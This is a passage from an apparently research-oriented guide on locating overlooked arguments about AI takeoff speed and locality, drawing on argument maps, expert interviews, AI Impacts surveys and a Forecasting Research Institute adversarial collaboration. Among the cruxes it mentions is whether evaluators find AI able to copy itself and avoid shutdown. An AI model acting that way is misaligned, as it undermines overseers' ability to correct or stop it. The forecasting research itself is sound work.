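|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there eventually be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will there be a jump near human level without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
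| How will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling in weeks to months | Doubling in years or longer |
| Will many systems have comparable power? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree about the intelligence explosion, so Ana's belief in one can't by itself explain why she would side with Yudkowsky. She also needs a reason to expect a jump or a concentration of power.

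For a jump up to human level, the first question on the map is whether hardware or software will be the last thing needed. If it is hardware, the next question is whether an AI with slightly less of it would be almost as capable. If it is software, a jump could happen in two ways. There may be few breakthroughs left, so that each is a large step, or the last piece may be a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. A computer copy of a human brain is an example of the second, because a copy that is 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the ability.

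The map is most useful for finding arguments that overlap. For example, the difficulty of making small improvements to an AI near human level affects how many breakthroughs remain, how fast the economy grows, how much a leader gains from extra hardware, and whether the first AI to reach human level overshoots it. Someone who thinks such improvements are easy could list four reasons to expect a local, fast takeoff, give each a factor of 1.5, and multiply them to get about 5. But they would have counted one belief four times, and that belief might justify only a factor of 2.

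In the map, a faster takeoff makes concentration more likely only through other boxes. For example, it can make it harder for followers to copy the leader in time, or give companies more reason to use their discoveries in secret than to sell them.

The project acknowledged flaws in its map. The map puts intelligence, capability and economic usefulness on a single scale, although they can increase by different amounts. A language model's accuracy on some test might rise from 99% to 99.9%, in line with the trend, and that gain might take it from writing news articles to running companies. The map also doesn't separate a jump in intelligence from a small rise that carries AI past the whole human range. Those are separate arguments on AI Impacts' list, so someone who believes only one of them would find the map less helpful than the list. The map also leaves out an intelligence explosion in which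 software and hardware speed each other up, though neither could cause one alone. Davidson and colleagues have since modelled that case.

The map's largest gap is its lack of probabilities from experts. The project planned to ask experts for a probability at each box, which would have shown how much each argument mattered to each of them. When it published *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, it had tested its methods only on its own team. Experts disagreed about what the terms meant, and a date for human-level AI is no use if each person means something different by it. The project thought the map might be more useful than any numbers in it. The map can show Ana where her reasons overlap, but she has to supply the factors herself.

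A person working alone can do this on paper, without special software. *List of disagreements in AI safety* puts the questions that matter most for decisions at the top and indents beneath them the questions whose answers would settle them. The innermost questions are the cruxes, because their answers determine all the others. If Ana arranged her reasons this way, she would quickly see whether three of them ended at the same question.

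Language models can now draw such maps from written arguments. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes a program that extracts an argument's structure and then its probabilities, in minutes rather than the weeks people had needed. Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the testing preliminary. The results still need checking by hand. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the same thesis, breaks down the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI into six probabilities and gives a total risk of about 5%, although the six numbers multiply to 6.4%.

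Koçak and colleagues' program looks for the disagreements that produce others. It compared the AI researchers Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. One of the basic disagreements it found was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Settling that one would also settle four of their other disagreements. On this reading, their dispute about whether people can control AI is largely about takeoff speed. But the program worked from separate interviews, and neither man had the chance to correct its analysis.

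## Interviewing researchers who hold strong positions

Ana can see on her own that the listed arguments don't explain all her confidence, but she may overlook a premise that seems too obvious to mention, which an interviewer can ask about. AI Impacts suggested such interviews in 2018. It advised anyone who might make a bad impression on AI researchers to practise elsewhere first, because one poor interview could make similar people less willing to be interviewed.

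Several groups have since interviewed researchers about takeoff or about AI doing AI research. None of the studies below was designed to find arguments missing from AI Impacts' list, but they turned up a few.

### What the interviews found

In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. It chose people who were fairly optimistic that advanced AI would be safe, and all five seemed to expect takeoff without a discontinuity. Their agreement is unsurprising, because a common reason for optimism was that gradual progress would give people time to fix problems.

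Gleave didn't expect a jump because he thought it would require a sudden insight, whereas AI seemed to advance through many small tricks and a lot of computing power. But he said a jump could also happen if funding for AI collapsed for some years and then came back, because researchers could suddenly use all the hardware progress they had missed. AI Impacts' list doesn't include this argument. A long pause in AI training might have the same effect if chip factories kept running.

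Hanson suggested using citations to measure how much progress depends on a few big ideas. The most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and he said the pattern is much the same in every field. But AI progress may be more concentrated in a few ideas than citations are in a few papers, if two changes really account for 88% of the gain in training efficiency.

Shah said he did not clearly understand why people at MIRI expected a fast takeoff. He thought their reasons would probably move him towards that view, but added that they might not, because he disagreed with MIRI about so much.

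*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI. Four thought a "hard takeoff" likely and one thought it unlikely. McLean's standard questions didn't cover takeoff, so the other twelve may also have had views on it. David Krueger, an AI researcher, found it highly plausible that the world would go from clever but manageable AIs to superhuman AIs out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the change to take between several months and a couple of years.

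One possible cause Krueger gave was that international tension could lead people to abandon safeguards. That could make a takeoff abrupt even if the technology improved smoothly. None of AI Impacts' eleven arguments covers this possibility.

In interviews in March 2024, Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies a narrower question, as Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes. Each had to imagine that 30 AI copies, thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, providing 900 times as much research labour, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

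The five researchers thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, with experiments as the main bottleneck. In the basic model, that would mean a λ of only about 0.1 to 0.4, though some progress comes from chips, which the scenario didn't speed up. The researchers also disagreed about what happens next, which the range doesn't show. Three of them gave separate answers for three and ten years' worth of progress, so the early pace can be compared with the later one.

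| Researcher | Speed-up over the first 3 years' worth | Speed-up over the next 7 years' worth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2.3–3.5 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 1.9–2.6 times |
| 5 | 3 times | At least 7 times |

Researchers 1 and 5 described progress that accelerates, while Researcher 4 described a burst that fades. All the estimates were very uncertain, but asking a follow-up question about this difference could have been more useful than asking for another estimate. One researcher thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed them up by 5%, while another thought it would make them ten times as fast.

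Asking researchers about specific tasks is a good way to locate their disagreements. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) showed eight researchers specific tasks and asked how much of their work AI would take over if it could do them. One said 60% of their time, and another said hours or days in a project of several months. Six of the eight expected a substantial effect. The researchers disagreed mainly about when AI would be able to do the engineering, and much less about which tasks mattered.

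### Company researchers and academics

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the interview study that addresses the feedback loop most directly. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. They found participants through papers on self-improving AI, conference workshops, personal contacts and other participants' recommendations.

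The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what signs would precede it, whether companies would release such AI, and what people should do about the risks. The table combines results from the paper and a later article, Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*.

| View | Number |
|---|---:|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
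| Current trends will continue until AI matches human AI researchers | 12 of the 21 who clearly addressed it |
| Some doubt that improvement would feed on itself explosively | 16 of 25 |
| Companies will keep AI that can do AI research to themselves | 10 of the 20 who clearly addressed it |
| Companies will release it publicly | 4 of the same 20 |
| Whoever gets such AI first could pull far ahead | 6 of 25 |

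At least three people must have expected AI to match human researchers and also had some doubt about an explosion. The count of six in the last row is a minimum, because the interviewers didn't ask whether one company would pull ahead.

The numbers also depend on how the answers were sorted. Field worked out the themes alone, and Anthropic's Claude classified the transcripts for several of the results. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced research AI for internal use, but the breakdown of clear answers shows ten.

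The reasons are more useful than the counts. Twelve people said selling such an AI would help competitors, and ten mentioned scarce computing power. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would lose money by letting customers use those chips. As AI gets better at research, companies gain more from using it than from selling it, which Field calls an "incentive flip". This could make a fast takeoff more local, because the best AI would stop spreading just when it became most useful for research. But ten people said companies need revenue and investors, and seven thought the government might intervene.

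Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. To explain the difference, participants suggested that believers choose to work at AI companies, that employees see progress firsthand, and that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. An interviewer could test the first two explanations by asking people what they believed before they joined. If they already expected an intelligence explosion, working there didn't convince them, though people often misremember their old opinions.

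Academics may also have reasons to say less than they believe. One PhD student said that people who raise the subject in academic circles risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The difference between the two groups could therefore partly reflect what people feel free to say.

### Whom to interview

These studies mostly missed the people whose views puzzled AI Impacts. AI Impacts chose optimists. McLean approached people at MIRI, but none were available. Many of the people McLean interviewed criticised MIRI. Forethought's five interviewees came from the interviewers' own contacts and probably best represent people who expect fairly quick progress. Only 14% of the people Field and colleagues invited took part, and anyone who thought the whole subject was silly had little reason to spend an hour on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* mentions a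 much larger set of about 100 interviews by Vael Gates, but these were about AI risk in general.

Interviewers looking for missing arguments need people at both extremes, who are the most likely to have them, rather than the representative sample needed to measure how common an opinion is. People confident of a fast, local takeoff can explain what convinced them, and confident sceptics can explain which step they reject. *African Primary Care Research*, a guide to interviewing, recommends seeking out controversial figures and asking participants to suggest others with strong views. Friends tend to recommend people who agree with them, so Field and colleagues also asked for people who might disagree.

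Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, used simulations to show how much the number of interviews needed depends on who is interviewed. In one case there were 101 ideas, and the average person revealed fewer than a tenth of them. Hearing every idea generally took more than 1,000 interviews with people chosen at random, but only about 46 if each new person had at least one new idea. Van Rijnsoever also argues that a study must include anyone who has critical information that nobody else has. A study of the case for local takeoff could therefore interview 200 people and still be incomplete without Yudkowsky or someone who knows his reasons well.

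Moser and Korstjens (2017), in *Series: Practical guidance to qualitative research*, also describe choosing people who might contradict an emerging pattern. Field and colleagues found two such people. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible. Neither shares the usual view at their workplace, so it would be especially useful to know how they reached their own views.

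Some researchers will refuse to be interviewed. Koçak and colleagues avoided this problem by using existing podcast interviews, but they couldn't ask the speakers follow-up questions. Another option is to write a one-page summary of a researcher's published argument and ask them to correct it, because someone who can't spare an hour for an interview may still spare ten minutes to fix a mistake.

### Questions to ask

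An interview should have few main questions, to leave time for following up on the answers. *Interviewing to develop Patient-Reported Outcome (PRO) measures for clinical research* gives this advice for exploratory interviews with patients, and it applies equally well to researchers. Asking the questions in the following order keeps the interviewer's list from shaping the researcher's first answer.

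| Step | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Fix the definitions | "Suppose AI can do all the research at an AI company. How likely is it that AI will far surpass people at nearly everything within two years? If it does, how likely is it that one company will be at least a year ahead of every other?" |
| Ask for reasons | "What makes you think so?" "Can you tell me more about that?" "What would the second-best company be doing in the meantime?" |
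| Ask what would change their mind | "What could happen in the next year that would halve your probability?" "If that reason turned out to be wrong, what would your probability be?" |
| Show AI Impacts' list | "Which of these arguments matter to you?" "Which would you put differently?" "Which replies don't convince you?" "What is missing?" |
| Write up the argument and send it back | "Would you put your name to this?" "If not, what should I change?" |

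The definitions need care because a loose one can make people seem to agree when they don't. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion partly as "exponential growth in AI capabilities". But exponential growth can be steady, and METR's time horizons were already growing exponentially when people did nearly all the research. Someone who expects software to keep doubling every 4.5 months and someone who expects the doubling time to fall to a week could both accept that definition. McLean's participants disliked the definition of human-level AI and often answered about something else. In that case, the interviewer can write down the person's preferred definition and ask for a probability under each of the two definitions.

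As in Ana's own check, interviewees should give their reasons before they see anyone else's. Field and colleagues asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, and described it to those who hadn't, before asking about an intelligence explosion. The next question mentioned that AI might produce research that makes it a better researcher. This was reasonable for studying what people think about that idea, but it can't show who would have thought of it unprompted. If someone gives two reasons unprompted and later recognises six on the list, the interviewer should record the two sets separately.

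Asking researchers what would change their minds works well in practice. In Field and colleagues' study, possible milestones or evidence come up in 22 of the 25 transcripts. One researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if AI got better at judging research ideas in areas it hadn't trained on. That hasn't clearly happened yet, since newer models scored around chance or worse when choosing between research proposals in TASTE. Another researcher was waiting for AI that could do 40-hour tasks. Answers like these show which facts a person's view depends on, and they let the interviewer ask a year later whether that view has changed.

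When showing the list, the interviewer should ask about the replies as well as the arguments. Yudkowsky's complaint about the list was largely that he couldn't see how one of its replies worked. An interviewee might recognise every argument and still have a new reason to reject the usual reply to one of them.

Showing the interviewee a draft of the write-up often reveals what the interviewer misunderstood. Suppose the draft says that Ana expects one company to pull ahead because it will own the most chips. Ana replies that she expects this even if three companies have equally many, because the first to automate its research will stop selling its best AI, which the other two currently depend on buying. The interviewer had recorded a familiar argument about resources, when hers was about access to the best AI. Field and colleagues let participants check their quotations, which is good practice,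 but the summary around an accurate quotation can still be wrong.

### When to stop

Eventually, further interviews will mostly repeat earlier ones. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* recommends interviewing a few people, perhaps five, analysing what they said, and then looking for viewpoints the sample still lacks.

*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) gives a rule for deciding when to stop interviewing. Researchers count the different themes in the first four interviews, then count how many new ones each overlapping pair of later interviews adds. In the paper's example, the first four contain 37 themes. The fifth and sixth add seven, which is 19% of 37. The sixth and seventh add four, or 11%, and the seventh and eighth add one, or 3%. Researchers who chose a 5% threshold can stop after the eighth.

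In two fairly uniform sets of interviews, this kind of rule typically ended the interviewing after the researchers had heard about 80% of the themes. In a more varied set, it ended the interviewing at 62% to 71%. People who disagree about takeoff are a varied group, so a 5% threshold would probably end the interviewing too early.

Themes that appear late may also matter more here than in most studies. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, examined five sets of interviews and found that 15 to 23 interviews were enough to hear 90% of the themes. But new themes kept appearing almost until the last interview, and many came from only one person. Someone studying how patients choose medicines can usually ignore a theme that one person in 40 mentions, but when the aim is to find a missing argument, that theme could be the argument.

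If the interviewer chooses researchers at random, 25 interviews have a 93% chance of including someone who holds an argument that 10% of researchers hold, but only a 40% chance if 2% hold it. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that it takes 29 interviews to have an 80% chance of hearing a theme at least twice if 10% of people hold it.

The stopping rule also works best when applied to each camp separately. If the interviewer talks to eight sceptics and the last two add nothing new, that is a reason to stop interviewing sceptics, but the interviewer may not have heard all the reasons for expecting a local takeoff. Moser and Korstjens say researchers often do two or three more interviews to confirm that they have heard enough. Those would be most useful with people who seem least likely to agree with the results so far.

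### Answers that mislead

Leading questions can be hard to notice. Forethought's interview script gave people more help in finding speed-ups than in finding limits. Whenever someone mentioned a bottleneck, the interviewer asked whether abundant AI labour could get around it. The interviewer then read out possible ways to save computing power that the person hadn't mentioned. The script also included a question about other bottlenecks, but no matching list of obstacles. In a fairer version, the interviewer would also ask why each proposed saving might fail.

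Field and colleagues asked people whether they expected an intelligence explosion and then whether they were sceptical of any parts of it. This wording may have biased answers the other way, towards doubt, because most experts can find some part of a scenario to doubt when asked. The 16 people who expressed doubt may therefore include some who basically expect an explosion.

Confidentiality can keep researchers at AI companies from sharing what an interviewer wants to know. Forethought's interviewer promised anonymity and no questions about the details of anyone's current work. These promises make people more willing to talk, but the reasons for their positions may depend on those details. Van Rijnsoever notes that an idea is harder to find when someone has a strategic reason not to share it.

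The interviewer can still ask how much the secret matters: "Does anything you can't tell me affect your answer? What would your probability be without it?" If Ana worked at an AI company and her probability would fall from 60% to 40% without the secret, the secret multiplies her odds by 2.25. Accounting for it would reduce her unexplained factor from 3.7 to about 1.6, small enough to ignore. People outside the company couldn't check the evidence, but they would know that Ana's view rests on evidence she can't share, not on an argument missing from the list. Field suggests that a US government centre could run regular anonymous interviews with researchers at the top companies to learn what they expect, separately from what their employers say in public.

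Money affects what people say and perhaps what they believe. An employee with shares in an AI company gains if investors expect an intelligence explosion, and an academic who built a career on a rival approach may lose if language models are enough. Neither fact makes anyone's argument wrong. An interviewer can ask about these interests after asking for the person's reasons, when the question is less likely to make the person defensive, and then look for someone without those interests who makes the same argument. In Field and colleagues' study, former company employees had mixed views, but there were only four, and some may have kept their shares.

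Some answers express a mood more than a reason. One of Forethought's interviewees was glad that others expected computing power to be a bottleneck, because an explosion from software alone sounded "terrifying". That explains why the person might hope for a bottleneck, but it isn't evidence that there will be one. Interviewers can also treat a mood as evidence. McLean admits partly guessing from "the vibe of the conversation" when charting how many breakthroughs people thought human-level AI would need.

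A mood can still come from evidence that the person hasn't put into words. One of Field and colleagues' participants thought company researchers believed in fast progress largely because they had watched it happen. According to the participant, they remembered sceptics' arguments from two and four years earlier, which had "just turned out to be false". AI Impacts' list could include the argument that predicted obstacles to AI have a poor record, so people should give less weight to current predictions of obstacles. To test this argument, the interviewer would need to ask who predicted which obstacles and when. They would also need to ask about the predictions that came true, because people at a successful AI company probably remember the failed ones better.

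## Surveys and structured debates between opposing camps

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and six said that whoever first gets AI that can do AI research could pull far ahead. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share of researchers who think so could be anywhere from about 9% to 45%. If the same share of 300 randomly chosen researchers said so, the range would shrink to roughly 19–29%. A survey can therefore show how common a view or a reason is, which a small set of interviews can't.

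Surveys are worse at finding new reasons. Gleave told AI Impacts that a jump could happen if funding for AI collapsed and later came back. If AI Impacts had instead sent out a form with its eleven arguments and a box to tick beside each, Gleave would have had nowhere to add that idea. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* similarly criticizes skilled forecasters for often publishing probabilities on important questions without the arguments behind them. Knowing that the typical expert gives fast takeoff a 10% chance doesn't help anyone work out whether AI Impacts' list is complete.

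An open-ended survey question solves part of this problem. If 2% of researchers hold an argument that the survey doesn't list, a random sample of 300 respondents will almost certainly include at least one of them, while 25 interviews have only a 40% chance. But people usually write only a line or two, and nobody is there to ask what they meant.

### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

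AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the latest survey, from 2024, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was larger, with 2,778 respondents. For that survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 each. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15% answered.

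AI Impacts asked a random group of 299 respondents how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
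|---|---:|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

The median answer is in the middle row, but 47% thought the argument more likely wrong than right, and 29% thought the opposite. The wording makes these answers hard to interpret. Someone who thinks the loop could be that strong, but probably won't be, might still call the argument broadly correct. Someone who expects superintelligence very soon might call the argument unlikely, because factories and clinical trials could slow technology as a whole.

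Other respondents were asked to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. They gave a median chance of 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and 60% within thirty.

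That 10% is the closest of these figures to a probability of fast takeoff, but the two years could begin after most of the takeoff is over. AI might automate AI research in one year, surpass every scientist in the next, and take four more to do plumbing cheaply and reliably, and the two years would start only then. None of these questions covers locality or a jump, so a researcher who expects ten companies to race ahead together could give the same answers as one who expects a single winner.

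Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the results with earlier surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The medians on takeoff were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the 60% had been 50% in 2016. But between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than 30 years. So researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive changed much more than their forecasts of what would happen next. Perhaps the two forecasts rest on different evidence, or few respondents had thought much about what comes afterwards.

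Small changes in wording greatly affected the answers about timing. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the answer was 17 years away. When it named some years and asked for the probability by each, the answers put that 50% chance 34 years away. Other respondents were asked when machines could do every *occupation*, and their combined forecast was 2116, almost seventy years later than for every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, but the people asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. If wording can move a date by almost seventy years, the difference between a 10% and a 20% chance of fast takeoff may not mean much.

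### Who answers

The result is also uncertain because 85% of the people asked didn't answer. If only 15% of them would have called the intelligence explosion argument likely, the share among everyone asked would be 17%, not 29%.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said the results might be biased towards alarm. They pointed to the framing of the questions and to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median estimate as everyone else, a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar.

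This check is a good answer to the concern that alarmed people were more eager to take part, but it doesn't address the framing. It also concerns extinction rather than takeoff. However, AI Impacts publishes the anonymised responses, so anyone could run the same check on the takeoff questions.

The opposite check would be more useful for AI Impacts' puzzle, which is about well-informed people. Only about 10% of respondents, or roughly 30 people per takeoff question, said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If those 30 gave fast takeoff a much higher probability than the rest did, that would be some evidence that the puzzle is real.

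Who is asked can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard, which used an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The two surveys differed slightly in question and date, but the audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

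### Eight weeks of argument

People who disagree can't answer each other in a survey. In an adversarial collaboration, they work together to find out why they disagree, or to design a test that could show who is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a structured debate in April and May 2023 on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

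*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) found that neither sceptics nor concerned participants moved substantially towards the other group. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk from AI rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion may not explain that fall, because many participants said that the arguments hadn't caused their changes, and people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again.

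The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the first claim in that group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

Such small changes are common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers from other adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which is useful even if nobody switches sides.

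### What carries over to takeoff

Someone can expect a fast, local takeoff and expect it to go well, so the probabilities of catastrophe aren't evidence about takeoff. The participants' timelines are more relevant. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

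The sceptics therefore seem to expect more than 350 years between very capable AI and AI that runs the world. They may expect an extremely slow takeoff, or they may expect people to stay in charge of AI far cleverer than themselves. The institute lists the reason for this gap as a question for further research. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that sceptics tend to expect gradual change and concerned experts tend to expect more abrupt shifts, which suggests that takeoff was at least part of the disagreement.

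The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The case for an intelligence explosion is one such many-step argument, so another measurement of how fast AI companies are moving might persuade sceptics even if a better explanation of the argument did not.

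One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Ana had to look for that kind of deference in her own estimate.

### How much a question is worth

Participants proposed cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers might change people's views about 2100. The institute scored each crux partly by its value of information, which measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their probability estimate.

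The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the project's published data and code, records three probabilities for each person and crux: that the outcome will happen, P(U); that the crux will resolve as yes, P(c); and that the outcome will happen if the crux resolves as yes, P(U|c). One participant, under the alias Eve, gave AI-caused extinction a 3% chance. She gave a 15% chance to a crux about highly destructive cyberattacks, but that crux had no value for her because her 3% would stay the same if the attacks happened.

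A simple way to calculate the value is to average the size of the change over both possible answers:

value = P(c) × |P(U|c) − P(U)| + P(not c) × |P(U|not c) − P(U)|

Suppose Ana gives a fast, local takeoff a 60% chance and Ben, a sceptic, gives it 10%. Their crux is whether, by the end of 2027, one company's internal models will be at least six months ahead of everyone else's.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
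| Chance of a local, fast takeoff now | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a six-month lead | 25% | 10% |
| Chance of takeoff if there is such a lead | 72% | 28% |
| Chance of takeoff if there isn't | 56% | 8% |
| Value of the question | 6 points | 3.6 points |

For Ana, the calculation is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 percentage points. The weighted average of her two conditional probabilities must equal her current probability, and here a quarter of 72% plus three quarters of 56% is 60%. People often break this rule when they guess all four numbers, so asking for three and calculating the fourth is safer. If Ana had said 60% overall, a 90% chance of the lead and 50% if it happened, her probability without the lead would have to be 150%, which is impossible, so she would need to revise her estimates.

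Learning for certain whether the takeoff would happen would change Ana's probability by 48 points on average and Ben's by 18. The answer to the question about the lead would change Ana's probability by an eighth of her 48 points and Ben's by a fifth of his 18.

But learning the answer to the question would hardly narrow the gap between Ana and Ben. They are 50 points apart now, and would be 44 apart if the lead appeared and 48 apart if it didn't. The gap changes little because either result would move them both in the same direction. On average it would shrink by about 3 points (6%) if Ana is right about how likely the lead is, or 2.4 points (about 5%) if Ben is.

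The real study had a similar result. One of its best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. For at least half the people in each group, at least one question was at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle's answer.

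One reason to expect low numbers is that a person's current probability already reflects what they expect to happen by 2030. If two people agreed on how a question would probably turn out and what each answer would mean, they would already mostly agree about the outcome.

Cruxes could still work better for takeoff than for extinction. The institute found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for extinction by 2100. But Christiano's test measures takeoff speed by economic growth, and a fast takeoff could be over before 2030, so forecasters wouldn't need to guess how evidence from 2028 bears on an event seventy years later.

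Participants also have to avoid choosing a question only because everyone can answer it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports a test from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that searching for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral points. Similarly, Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree to bet on a mathematics olympiad, but the result revealed little about takeoff.

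### A question with two meanings

The institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts called LEAP. *Introducing LEAP* reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, including AI that does years of research in days or weeks. A commenter objected to presenting the 23% as a probability, because the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the "rapid" scenario best matched reality.

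Suppose one expert is sure that 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of a takeoff so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both could answer 23%, but only the second thinks an obvious takeoff is possible. The institute later changed its report to describe the answers as predicted shares of the panel.

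The commenter also objected that the scenarios left out slower progress. Even in the slowest one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match and that the question wasn't meant to capture extremes. That is reasonable for a general survey, but takeoff is one of the extremes, and the "rapid" option would have included both a few years of very good progress and an intelligence explosion.

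Even the format in which people give a probability can change their answer. The same commenter cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

Experts can be wrong even when survey questions are clearly worded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

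### A survey about takeoff

A survey meant to find missing considerations should start with an open question, before later questions can suggest answers to respondents. It also needs to ask for separate forecasts of speed, discontinuity and locality. Such a survey would take perhaps twenty minutes to complete.

| Part | Questions |
|---|---|
| Open question | "Suppose AI can do all the research at an AI company. What do you expect to happen over the next two years, and why?" |
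| Speed | "How likely is it that AI becomes far better than the best people at nearly all mental work within those two years?" |
| Discontinuity | "How likely is it that one new system in that time improves on the best earlier one by as much as two years of progress at the previous rate?" |
| Locality | "How likely is it that, by the end of the two years, one company has AI that no other company will match for at least another year?" "How likely is that if AI has become far better than people?" |
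| Listed arguments | "How much does this argument raise or lower each of your answers?" "Had you thought of it before today?" |
| Conditional forecasts | "How likely is it that one company's internal models are six months ahead of all others by the end of 2027?" "If they are, what are your answers on speed and locality?" |

The second locality question is included because multiplying its answer by the answer on speed gives the probability of a takeoff that is both fast and local. The discontinuity question uses two years of progress instead of AI Impacts' usual ten because ten years of progress at AI's recent pace would be an unreasonably large jump.

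The listed arguments should include the usual replies and the reasons raised in interviews, such as companies keeping their best AI to themselves. Each respondent should see them in a random order. Including one obviously weak argument would also help show how many people rate everything as important.

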